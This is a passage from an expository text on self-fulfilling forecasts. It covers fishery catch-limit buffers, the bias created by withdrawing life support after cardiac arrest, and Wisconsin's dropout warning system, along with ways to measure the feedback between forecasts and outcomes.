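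Under the legal text in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), each regional council must have a rule for the acceptable catch that accounts for scientific uncertainty and the council's policy on risk. A council may base that policy on a probability of at least 50% that the acceptable catch will not cause overfishing. It may weigh economic, social and ecological trade-offs, but the acceptable catch can never exceed the overfishing limit.

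The Pacific Council, which covers the West Coast, introduced its buffer for groundfish, such as rockfish and sole, through an amendment summarised in its *Groundfish FMP Amendment 23*. Its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes the current method. The Council's scientific committee sets σ, the uncertainty of the estimated overfishing limit, with minimum values that depend on how much data the assessment had. The Council chooses P*, the accepted probability that the acceptable catch is above the true limit, and cannot set it higher than 0.45.

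To get a formula from these two numbers, suppose that the logarithm of the true limit is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate, with standard deviation σ. If the acceptable catch is m times the estimate, the chance that it exceeds the true limit is the share of a standard normal distribution below ln(m)/σ. Setting that share equal to P* and solving for m gives

acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(σ·z(P*)),

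where z(P*) is the value below which a share P* of the standard normal distribution lies. At P* = 0.45 it is −0.126, and at P* = 0.40 it is −0.253. The table shows the resulting multipliers.

| Uncertainty σ | P* = 0.499 | P* = 0.45 | P* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.913 |
| 0.535 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.873 |
| 2.0 | 0.995 | 0.778 | 0.602 |

The Council's published limits are consistent with this formula. For sablefish, widow rockfish, chilipepper rockfish and northern yellowtail rockfish, the acceptable catch is 93.5% of the overfishing limit in 2027 and 93.0% in 2028. If P* is 0.45, these ratios imply a σ of about 0.535 in 2027 and 0.58 in 2028. Since 2021, the Council has used a σ that changes over time, and these figures suggest that it grows as an assessment gets older. The Council had approved a general increase in σ by June 2019, according to the *National Marine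 Fisheries Service Report on Phased-In Approaches to Changing Harvest Limits* (2019).

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *PFMC Decision Document* (2026) reports that the scientific committee applied a σ of 2.0, the largest in the table, to Pacific sardine for the 2026–27 season. Sardines have a short generation time, and the committee had no new assessment, so it reused the previous year's overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes. The formula gives an acceptable catch of about 3,610 tonnes at P* = 0.45 and 2,800 at P* = 0.40.

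Other regions accept different risks. Under a policy that took effect in 2011, the Mid-Atlantic council accepted a 40% chance of overfishing for a typical species whose population was at or above its target size (*Fisheries of the Northeastern United States*). When its scientists could not estimate the uncertainty in the overfishing limit, the default was to use 75% of the fishing rate that gives maximum sustainable yield (Gulf Council, *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*, 2019).

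The multiplier works like the shrinkage factor c, with a catch of zero as the cautious baseline. The reason for shrinking here is that the true limit is unknown and catching too much is worse than catching too little, rather than feedback as in the trading example. Suppose the loss from each tonne above the true limit is k times the loss from each tonne below it. The catch with the lowest expected loss then exceeds the true limit with probability 1/(1 + k). A P* of 0.45 corresponds to k = 1.22, and a P* of 0.40 to k = 1.5. By this standard, which neither the guidelines nor the Council uses, both policies are only mildly cautious.

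A buffer of this size would do little against the forecast trap. If the manager with Model 2 took 93.5% of the recommended catch, the stock would settle at 5.04 and the catch would rise by about 3%. The buffer protects against the uncertainty that σ measures, but a growth curve with the wrong shape can cause a much larger error.

### What the buffers cost and what they protect

The buffer's direct effect on a single stock's catch limit is easy to calculate. In 2027 it lowers the acceptable catch of sablefish by 971 tonnes and of widow rockfish by 320 tonnes. The cut is much deeper for some other stocks, reaching 39% for longspine thornyhead. But a lower limit only reduces the catch if fishers would otherwise have exceeded it, and on the West Coast they often wouldn't have.

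NMFS and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) compares catches with limits from 2011 to 2024. In 2024, fishers caught less than half of the limit for 74% of stocks and groups of stocks, and less than a quarter for 45%. They did not reach 90% of the limit for any. Over the whole period, only 14 stocks or groups exceeded 90% of their limit in any year, though petrale sole and northern sablefish each did so in eight years.

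A low limit on one species can still prevent fishers from catching others that live alongside it. In 2015, one vessel caught so much canary rockfish in a single haul that it exceeded its quota and could not fish in its part of the fishery until 2017. A new assessment in 2015 had found more canary rockfish, but the limits did not rise until 2017. Cutting the limit for a scarce species by a few percent could therefore cost more than the forgone catch of that species is worth.

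Limits for several important stocks have fallen since 2020, and the fishing industry has complained. The 2025 report attributes the declines partly to new assessments and partly to the changing σ. For two of the stocks, the Council's figures suggest the assessments mattered more. Between 2020 and 2025, the limit for canary rockfish dropped 58% and the limit for shortspine thornyhead dropped 68%. If the Council had set the 2025 limits equal to the overfishing limits, the drops would still have been about 53% and 63%.

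Managers have mostly kept catches within the limits. According to the report, catches exceeded six of more than 570 annual limits in 14 years. Two of the six were for shortbelly rockfish, whose limit was 500 tonnes although the acceptable catch was 5,789 tonnes, so there was little risk of overfishing. This record doesn't show that the limits were low enough, because nobody knows the true overfishing limits.

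Revisions to the estimates can be much larger than the buffers. The overfishing limit for sablefish fell from 39,085 tonnes in 2025 to 14,935 for 2027, and the limit for widow rockfish fell from 12,254 tonnes to 4,916. Some of the drop may reflect real changes in the stocks. But if most of it corrects earlier errors, the 2025 buffers of 6.5% for sablefish and 8.3% for widow rockfish were far too small, and taking the full catch allowed would have been overfishing.

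Recoveries are not clear evidence for the buffers either. Most of the West Coast stocks that were overfished in 2011 had recovered by 2017, but rebuilding plans had kept their limits especially low. In June 2026, the Council voted to remove the plans for yelloweye rockfish and California quillback rockfish because both had recovered (*Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28*). The estimated overfishing limit for California quillback rose from 2 tonnes in 2025 to 13 in 2027. Rockfish grow slowly, so the estimate probably changed more than the stock did.

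One option in the 2025 report is to raise the maximum P* from 0.45 to 0.499. For stocks with the current multiplier of 0.935, this would increase the acceptable catch by about 7% and remove almost the entire buffer. The scientific committee would first have to confirm that the change didn't require a different σ.

Managers have also raised limits by updating the forecasts. In January, an NMFS emergency rule (2026) increased that year's limits for shortspine thornyhead, canary rockfish and petrale sole to relieve what the agency called significant direct economic loss. In June, a second NMFS rule (2026) extended the increase. Both cite new "catch-only projections" that showed larger stocks than the assessments behind the original limits. These projections rerun an existing assessment with updated catches. If fishers have caught less than the earlier forecast assumed, the new projection will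 show a larger stock, even if the model of how the fish grow and reproduce is unchanged.

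## Predicting death after cardiac arrest

During a cardiac arrest, the brain gets no oxygen, so a patient may remain in a coma even after the heart is restarted. Over the next few days, doctors run tests to judge how badly the brain is damaged. If they expect the patient to die or never to recover in any meaningful way, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient's death is then recorded as a correct prediction, although doctors can't find out whether the patient would have recovered with continued life support.

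Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe such a decision for Hans, a 62-year-old man whose tests indicate severe brain damage. They think withdrawing support can be highly reasonable in his case. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, so the mistake can't be learned from.

According to the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, *Part 11*, most deaths from brain injury in these patients occur after doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, explain that each such death reinforces doctors' belief that the prognosis was poor. Doctors may then be too pessimistic about the next patient.

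### One hundred patients

Suppose that of 100 comatose patients, 60 will die whatever the doctors do and 40 would survive with continued treatment. Predictor A flags 54 of the 60 as certain to die, but also 4 of the 40. Predictor B is more conservative and flags 30 of the 60 and none of the 40. The table compares the outcomes if every patient stays on life support with the outcomes if doctors withdraw it from every flagged patient.

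| | A, support continues | A, flagged patients lose support | B, support continues | B, flagged patients lose support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 54 of 58 | 58 of 58 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Unflagged patients who die | 6 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 30 of 70 | 30 of 70 |
| Correct predictions | 90% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Total deaths | 60 | 64 | 60 | 60 |

If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, A has a historical risk of 0.10 and a deployment risk of 0.06, while B has 0.30 for both. In the trading example, the cautious forecaster did worse on past data but could do better in use. Here the cautious predictor, B, does worse on both and is safer only in that it causes less harm. A's accuracy rises from 90% to 94% only because four people die who would otherwise have lived. This is steering, as with the forecasters who exaggerated to get a better score, but nobody here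 intends it.

Once every flagged patient loses life support, they all die, so no flag can turn out to be wrong. The only errors left are deaths among unflagged patients, so flagging more people can never lower a predictor's recorded accuracy. A predictor that flagged all 100 patients would be correct for 60 of them if support continued. In use it would be correct for all 100, because the other 40 would die when they lost support. Refitting A to the new records wouldn't expose the problem, because all the flagged patients would have died and most of the others would have lived, so the flags would stay the same.

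A better loss would be measured on patients who all kept their treatment, and it would weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Suppose that flagging a patient who would survive is k times as bad as failing to flag one who will die. A's loss is then 6 + 4k and B's is 30, so B is better if k is above 6. A doctor who withdraws support only when the chance of recovery is below 1% is using a k of 99. The k was 1.22 for the fishing council that accepted a 45% risk of overfishing.

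### A harmful model that still ranks patients well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when this can happen to medical models in general. It measures *discrimination*, or how well a model ranks patients, by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predictor A's AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 when flagged patients lose support.

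Here, a model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. It is *harmful* if some group of patients does worse after deployment than under the previous treatment policy. A model that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

Their analysis covers two groups of patients and one treatment, which doctors previously gave either to everyone or to no one. The hospital then starts treating only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. Suppose the model predicts survival, everyone used to get the treatment, and the treatment helps both groups. Treating only the group with the better prognosis then always harms the other group and never lowers the AUC. The patients who lose the treatment already had worse prospects, so the gap between the groups widens and the model ranks patients at least as well as before.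 This result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past data.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital gives the treatment only to those whom a model predicts will survive longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. To add some invented numbers, suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that with radiotherapy 40% of them survive six months, compared with 60% of the other patients. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The new policy therefore halves their six-month survival rate, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

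A higher AUC is not always a bad sign. In this two-group setting, its meaning depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before | Treated now | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |

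The third row covers the usual kind of preventive care. If doctors start giving a useful drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, some of the predicted attacks don't happen and the model seems less accurate. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then drop the model even though using it was saving lives.

A loss of calibration is a clearer sign that something has changed. On the old data, the tumour model correctly gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving, but now only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, doctors treat patients as before or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed nobody's outcome, and they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

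Losing calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. The readmission forecasts on the hospital ward lost calibration because the nurses' visits worked. An analyst can also refit the tumour model to predict 20%, which restores calibration without helping anyone.

The definition of harm also leaves out part of the problem after cardiac arrest, because it compares outcomes with those under earlier practice. Suppose hospitals already withdraw support from every patient with a certain test result. A model trained on their records will predict death for these patients, and it will stay calibrated if doctors keep withdrawing support. The model hasn't changed any outcomes, so it isn't harmful by this definition, even if some of the patients could have recovered.

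Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations. Harmful self-fulfilling models arose with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They acknowledge that their setting is deliberately simple. Real models use many features, and past doctors rarely treated everyone alike.

### What the 2025 guidelines require

European and American guidelines from 2025 are both meant to keep doctors from acting on a mistaken prediction of a poor outcome. In *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025*, Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025) treat such a prediction as a worse error than a mistaken prediction of a good outcome, so they want tests for a poor outcome to have a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of patients with a good outcome for whom the test predicted a poor one.

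Under the European guideline, doctors draw no conclusion until at least 72 hours after the heart restarts. They first rule out sedatives and anything else that could make the brain seem worse than it is. If the patient is still unconscious, a poor outcome is likely when at least two of these six findings are present:

- At 72 hours or later, the pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't blink when touched.
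- At 24 hours or later, stimulating a nerve in either arm produces no response in the brain's cortex.
- After 24 hours, an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is nearly flat or has flat stretches broken by bursts.
- At 48 or 72 hours, the blood contains more than 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that injured nerve cells release.
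- Within the first 72 hours, the patient's body jerks continuously for half an hour or more.
- A brain scan shows widespread damage from lack of oxygen.

The guideline also lists signs of a good outcome. If neither set of signs is conclusive, the prognosis is "indeterminate", and the review *The neurological phoenix* notes that this calls for prolonged observation. Doctors then fall back on a cautious baseline of continuing treatment.

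The American Heart Association starts counting the 72 hours later, once the patient is back at normal body temperature and off sedatives. For patients whom doctors have cooled to protect the brain, the wait typically ends at least five days after the heart restarts. The association tells doctors to combine several kinds of test and never to rely on a single finding. If the results conflict, doctors can continue to observe the patient and repeat the tests. The American guideline allows a high level of neurofilament light chain, another protein from injured nerve cells, to count towards a poor prognosis, while the European one advises against using it because researchers have not agreed on a threshold.

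Waiting matters because early tests can be very misleading. The American guideline cites 27 studies of pupils that did not react to light, tested at various times in the first week. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 52% and was lowest at 72 hours or later. The rate was as high as 75% for the absence of a normal arm movement in response to pain. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that most studies of the main tests found a false-positive rate of 0% at the recommended times. But the tests miss many patients who will do badly. Absent reflexes identify only about 20% of them, and a missing response in the cortex identifies 30% to 65%.

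Requiring two findings lowers the risk further. If two tests each gave a bad result for 5% of recoverable patients, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for only 1 in 400 of those patients. But the errors can have a common cause. For example, sedatives can suppress both reflexes and the EEG, so a second bad result is strong evidence only if the sedatives have worn off.

The research behind the guidelines is still subject to this loop. If doctors withdraw support because of a test result, the test's recorded false-positive rate will be zero even if the test is often wrong. Predictor A's rate was 10% while support continued and 0% once doctors withdrew it from flagged patients. The American Heart Association warns that this bias affects many published studies, and rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low.

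The European guideline also tells doctors to discuss prognosis and withdrawal separately, since a decision to withdraw should also consider age, other illnesses and the patient's wishes. The fever treatment trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* separates the two more strictly. An outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no advice about withdrawal. Before that assessment, doctors may not withdraw support merely because they expect a poor outcome.

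### Patients who stayed on life support

The best way to check a test is to follow patients who have bad results but keep their treatment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients from eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after the arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from full recovery to moderate disability, and 68 had died or were more severely disabled.

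The next table shows how often each test was wrong about the patients who recovered, using the last result available in each period.

| Finding | False positives within 7 days | False positives within 14 days | Poor outcomes identified within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent pupil and blink reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 | 25% |
| Very abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 44% |
| No response in the cortex | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
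| NSE of 90 micrograms per litre or more | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 10% |

Much of the improvement came from repeating the tests. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks instead of the last, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for the reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG.

Within seven days, 15 patients had at least two bad findings, and one of them recovered. That patient had absent reflexes and a very abnormal EEG, but a week later none of the patient's results were bad. By day 14, all 16 patients with at least two bad findings had a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues compare this with a study from Italy in which doctors did not withdraw life support and a patient registry from South Korea, where withdrawal also had little influence on the results. Neither had a false positive for any recommended pair of tests.

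This is good evidence for the two-test rule, but the German sample is small. With no false positives among 20 patients who recovered, the EEG's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%. The treating doctors also knew the test results, which could have affected later care. Elmer and colleagues raise a similar concern about countries where withdrawal is rare, because doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die.

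Excluding patients whose life support was withdrawn can also hide errors. Suppose doctors follow predictor A for only half of the patients it flags, and a researcher studies only the patients who stayed on life support. Two of the four wrongly flagged patients have died and are missing from the data. The researcher finds 2 false positives among 38 survivors, a rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

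Goetze and colleagues addressed this by examining 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were as bad as those of the patients with poor outcomes, or worse. For example, 48% had no response in the cortex, compared with 7% of the patients who did badly on continued treatment and none of those who recovered. Goetze and colleagues argue that if doctors had often given up on recoverable patients, the excluded group would have looked more like the patients who recovered. This is evidence that doctors did not withdraw treatment carelessly, but it can't rule out errors in the tests, because a recoverable patient with misleadingly bad results would look the same as a patient who could not recover.

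Long-term follow-up gives some further reassurance. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on a hospital where doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor results and left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive. None of them later made an unexpected recovery.

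### How often doctors withdraw support too early

Accurate tests protect patients only if doctors wait for the results. Elmer and colleagues studied records from one American centre between 2010 and 2022. When doctors there withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, they did so a median of 76 hours after the arrest, and within 37 hours in a quarter of cases. Among patients who woke up and survived, a quarter took 91 hours or longer to wake.

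An "indeterminate" result doesn't always lead to more observation. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Nearly all deaths from brain injury in that study followed withdrawal of treatment.

To estimate how many patients might have recovered, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of the patients because of their neurological prognosis, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

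In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the experts did so in only 16% of cases, and the median estimate was below 1%. The 64% figure is not the share of patients who would have recovered. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in about 1%. The share of cases with at least one estimate this high would also tend to grow if more experts reviewed each case.

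No one can check these estimates against what would have happened. The experts recognised good prospects in 30 test cases without knowing the outcomes, but those patients had recovered. The experts also trained in hospitals where the loop operates, so they may be too pessimistic. Without any assumption about the 1,431 patients, the records are consistent with a good outcome for anywhere between 26% and 86% of everyone in the study.

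### The cost of caution

Doctors who wait for two bad findings will continue to treat many patients who won't recover. In the German study, 68 patients had poor outcomes, and fewer than a quarter of them had two such findings by day 14. Of the 68, 43 died within the year, after about three months on average. Most of the others needed help with nearly everything, with a median score of 10 out of 100 on a scale of everyday independence. Where hospitals recorded the length of stay, patients with poor outcomes spent a median of 15 days in intensive care and 61 days in neurological rehabilitation.

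In the 100-patient example, using B instead of A saves four lives but continues treatment for 24 more patients who will die anyway. If each of the 24 stays in intensive care for ten extra days, that is 60 days of intensive care for each life saved. When beds are scarce, some of those days would otherwise have gone to other patients.

Families have to live with the uncertainty for longer. The American Heart Association recommends talking with them early and regularly about how long the prognosis will take and how uncertain it is. It cites research in which doctors and families disagreed about the goals of care for more than a quarter of critically ill patients, and warns that poor communication can lead to withdrawing life support too early.

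A family may also have good reasons to stop treatment while recovery is still possible. Elmer and colleagues mention the likely quality of the recovery and the burden of further intensive care. A doctor who called the prognosis indeterminate out of caution, while privately estimating a 3% chance of recovery, would be withholding information the family needs. It would be better to give them the most accurate estimate available and be cautious about acting on it, as a fund can keep its best forecast and take a smaller position. The European advice to separate prognosis from withdrawal of treatment makes this easier.

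Better tests could reduce the number of patients whose prognosis is uncertain. Goetze and colleagues also scored patients' behaviour on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, which runs from 0 to 23. Of the 71 patients with fewer than two bad findings in the first week, 19 never scored above 3 in the first two weeks, and 17 of those had a poor outcome. The other two recovered, so the low score wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 7% of the 29 patients in this group who recovered. The researchers had also chosen the cut-off using these same patients. A low score may help doctors and families prepare for a poor outcome, but withdrawing support because of it alone would bring back the kind of error that the two-test rule is meant to prevent.

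## School dropout warnings, and how to measure whether forecasts change outcomes

A grim forecast after a cardiac arrest can lead directly to the patient's death. A forecast that a 13-year-old will drop out of high school has less effect on the outcome, because school staff have to read it and find help for the student, and the help has to make a difference over the next four years. In Wisconsin, researchers had enough data to test whether such forecasts changed outcomes.

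Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. Each year, statistical models estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, on a scale from 0 to 100, using more than 40 facts such as attendance, test scores, suspensions and family income. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, DEWS labeled students high-risk if their score plus a margin of error was below 78.5, low-risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise.

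Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined about 215,000 students scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The scores therefore ranked students fairly well but were far too pessimistic. White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time 80% of the time, as did non-White students with a score of about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached these White students before the non-White students, although both groups were equally likely to graduate on time.

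### Students on either side of the cut-off

The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing flagged students with everyone else would not have shown whether the warnings worked, because flagged students were more likely to drop out anyway. The margin of error was about three points for nearly everyone, so a student who scored 75.4 was labelled high-risk and one who scored 75.6 was labelled moderate-risk. Students just above and just below the cut-off should be alike on average apart from the label, and the researchers found that they had similar attendance and backgrounds. If schools gave more help to high-risk students and the help worked, students just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

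| Labels compared | Distance from the cut-off | Students | Estimated change in graduation rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of moderate | up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| High instead of moderate | up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| High instead of moderate | up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low | up to 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

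The main estimate is the 4.8 points in the second row. An effect that large would equal the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe the results as robust to the choice of distance. The uncertainty is, but the estimate halves when the distance doubles.

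The comparison may also have missed part of the effect. Students on either side of the cut-off had almost the same score, so if counsellors responded to the score and ignored the label, outcomes would not jump at 78.5. The department also let schools choose their own cut-offs. But the comparison could overstate the total benefit if counsellors with limited time helped students just below the cut-off at the expense of those just above it.

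Nobody knows what help the labels led to. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The researchers limited the comparison to the roughly two thirds of districts that looked at the scores at least once a year, but even there, a weak effect could mean that schools did little or that their help didn't work.

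### What this implies for shrinking the scores

The estimates give a rough value for the feedback strength g. High-risk students' graduation rate is about 20 percentage points below the state average of 90%. If the label raised the whole group's rate by 4.8 points, the rate would have been 24.8 points below average without it, so g is 4.8/24.8, or 0.19. A forecast would then need a shrinkage factor of 0.84 to come true. Across the confidence interval, g ranges from −0.11 to 0.37 and the factor from 1.13 to 0.73. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether feedback calls for more cautious forecasts or bolder ones.

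If g is zero, shrinking makes things worse. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of graduating, and a cautious forecaster moves the forecast halfway to the state average, to 80%. This adds 0.01 to the expected squared error with no benefit. It also puts the student above the cut-off of 78.5, so the school no longer sees a high-risk label. Moving the cut-off along with the scores would restore the label, since shrinking all scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

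The actual scores needed to move towards the average because they were too pessimistic. Successful warnings could make scores look too low, but an effect of about five points can't explain a 45-point gap unless help was far more effective for students well below the cut-off. Recalibrating the scores on recent graduates, separately for each group where the errors differ, would correct this. Later records justify the correction whether or not anyone acts on the forecasts.

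### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each student. They trained one model on everything known about the students and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated for the first model and 68% for the second.

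They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If a programme adds five percentage points to the graduation chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. With about 65,000 students in each grade, that would be roughly 360 a year. They conclude that identifying the students who need help is fairly easy, partly because five high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and that the main obstacle is finding help that works.

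The argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. The Wisconsin data can't show this because they measure the effect only near the cut-off. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, report that job training in Switzerland tended to help unemployed people more if they were at higher risk of staying out of work. If school programmes worked the same way, individual scores would be more useful than the Wisconsin researchers suggest. The Wisconsin researchers think the opposite is plausible, because the students picked by school and district had better attendance and test scores and might respond more readily to help. Picking students by school and district would also overlook some struggling students in good schools.

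The state withdrew the scores in October 2023, and its page says that it is evaluating the system's future.

### Why more past data would not help

Before DEWS existed, no amount of data on earlier students could have shown how schools would respond to it. Schmitt proves a general version of this in *Algometrics*. Suppose the outcome is

Y = μ(H) + βA + noise,

where μ(H) is what past information H predicts, A is the action that people take because of the forecast, and β is the effect of one unit of action. While nobody acts on forecasts, A is zero and βA disappears. Every value of β then produces exactly the same history.

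In the trading example, the unshrunk forecaster's excess deployment risk ranged from zero without feedback to 1.82 at g = 1.35, yet records from before adoption would look the same at every value of g. Schmitt adds that records from a period with a different level of adoption have the same problem, because they don't contain the action that the analyst wants to evaluate.

Records from a period when people did act can also be misleading if those people always acted the same way. Zezulka and Genin describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and most had recovered. A test on past patients would have confirmed the rating. But if doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have denied new asthma patients the intensive care that had kept earlier ones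 alive.

### When historical risk is good enough

Historical risk is a fair guide to deployment risk if people's actions can't move outcomes far. Schmitt's *small-feedback bound* states this as

|feedback gap| ≤ L × average of (κ × size of the action).

Here κ limits how far one unit of action can shift the distribution of outcomes, measured by the earth mover's distance, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the outcome. With squared error, L is at most 1 for a yes-or-no outcome but has no limit if the outcome can take any value. The bound therefore doesn't strictly cover Schmitt's trading example unless returns have a maximum size.

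Schmitt doesn't apply the bound to schools, but the Wisconsin figures are enough to calculate it. Suppose the high-risk label raises the graduation rate by five points for the 11% of students who receive it, and the other labels have no effect. The feedback gap is then at most 0.11 × 0.05, or 0.0055. The researchers' own model, trained on the same students, had a squared error of 0.052. At the top of the confidence interval, an effect of 11.6 points, the gap would still be at most 0.013. Past error is therefore a reasonable guide to the system's average error in use, though the gap among high-risk students alone could be nine times as large.

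Forecasts can have a small feedback gap and still be valuable. In this example, 360 more students a year graduate, but the average error hardly changes. A school system would have to measure graduation directly to know whether its warnings helped.

The bound also can't replace an experiment, because the analyst still needs a value for κ.

### Randomised and staggered use

The most reliable way to measure feedback is to vary the action at random. A fund can randomise the size or timing of some of its orders, and a state can introduce a warning system to its schools in a random order. Market conditions then don't determine the size or timing of those orders, and differences between schools don't determine which ones get the system first.

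To see how much data this takes, suppose a fund randomises its orders with a variance of 0.01 and the noise in returns has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the estimated feedback coefficient is the noise divided by the orders' standard deviation and the square root of the number of observations n:

0.5/(0.1 × √n) = 5/√n.

With 2,500 observations, the standard error is 0.1. If the estimate were 1.35, Schmitt's value for the price impact γ, the 95% interval would run from about 1.15 to 1.55. The conservative forecaster with c = 0.25 would then overtake the unshrunk one at an adoption level between 39% and 52%. For one share with one return a day, 2,500 observations take about ten years, and the feedback might change in the meantime. Doubling the random variation would cut the number of observations needed to 625, but the fund's orders would also match its forecasts less closely.

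The same error in estimating γ distorts the estimated risk of an unshrunk forecaster much more than that of a conservative one. Suppose the true value is 1.35, the fund estimates 1.45, and everyone follows the forecast. The fund then overstates the unshrunk forecaster's deployment risk by 0.28 but understates that of the forecaster with c = 0.25 by only 0.02. So even with a rough estimate of feedback, a fund can be more confident about how a conservative forecast will perform.

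Schmitt's Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for regressions with several explanatory variables. If the analyst estimates p coefficients, including the one on the action, their combined error is at most

(σL/λ) × √(2p log(2p/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. In this formula, σ is the size of the noise, L is now the largest possible size of the explanatory variables taken together, and λ measures how much they vary independently. If ε is L times this error limit, the estimated deployment risk is off by at most 2Bε + ε², where B is the largest possible gap between the forecast and the expected outcome. Once actions vary at random, the analyst can therefore estimate deployment risk by ordinary regression.

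Because the guarantee covers the worst case, it is a poor guide to how many observations an experiment needs. If the same fund has a signal of ±1 and a random order of ±0.1, the formula gives an error bound of about 4.2 with 2,500 observations and δ = 0.05, while the usual 95% margin is only 0.2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 would require about 1.1 million observations.

The theorem also assumes that outcomes respond linearly to actions. If they don't, Schmitt shows that the coefficients can have an extra error of order ρ/λ, where ρ is the largest departure from linearity. With λ = 0.01, a departure of only 0.001 could shift the estimate by about 0.1, and more data would not correct it. Experiments with very small actions are therefore the most sensitive to this assumption.

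Randomisation would also have made the Wisconsin estimate more precise. The main comparison had a standard error of about 3.5 points because the researchers had to estimate how graduation rises with the score on each side of the cut-off. If the state had assigned the high-risk label at random to half of the same 1,888 students, and about 83% of all 1,888 had graduated, the standard error would have been about 1.7 points. An estimate of 4.8 points would then have had an interval from 1.4 to 8.2, which excludes zero.

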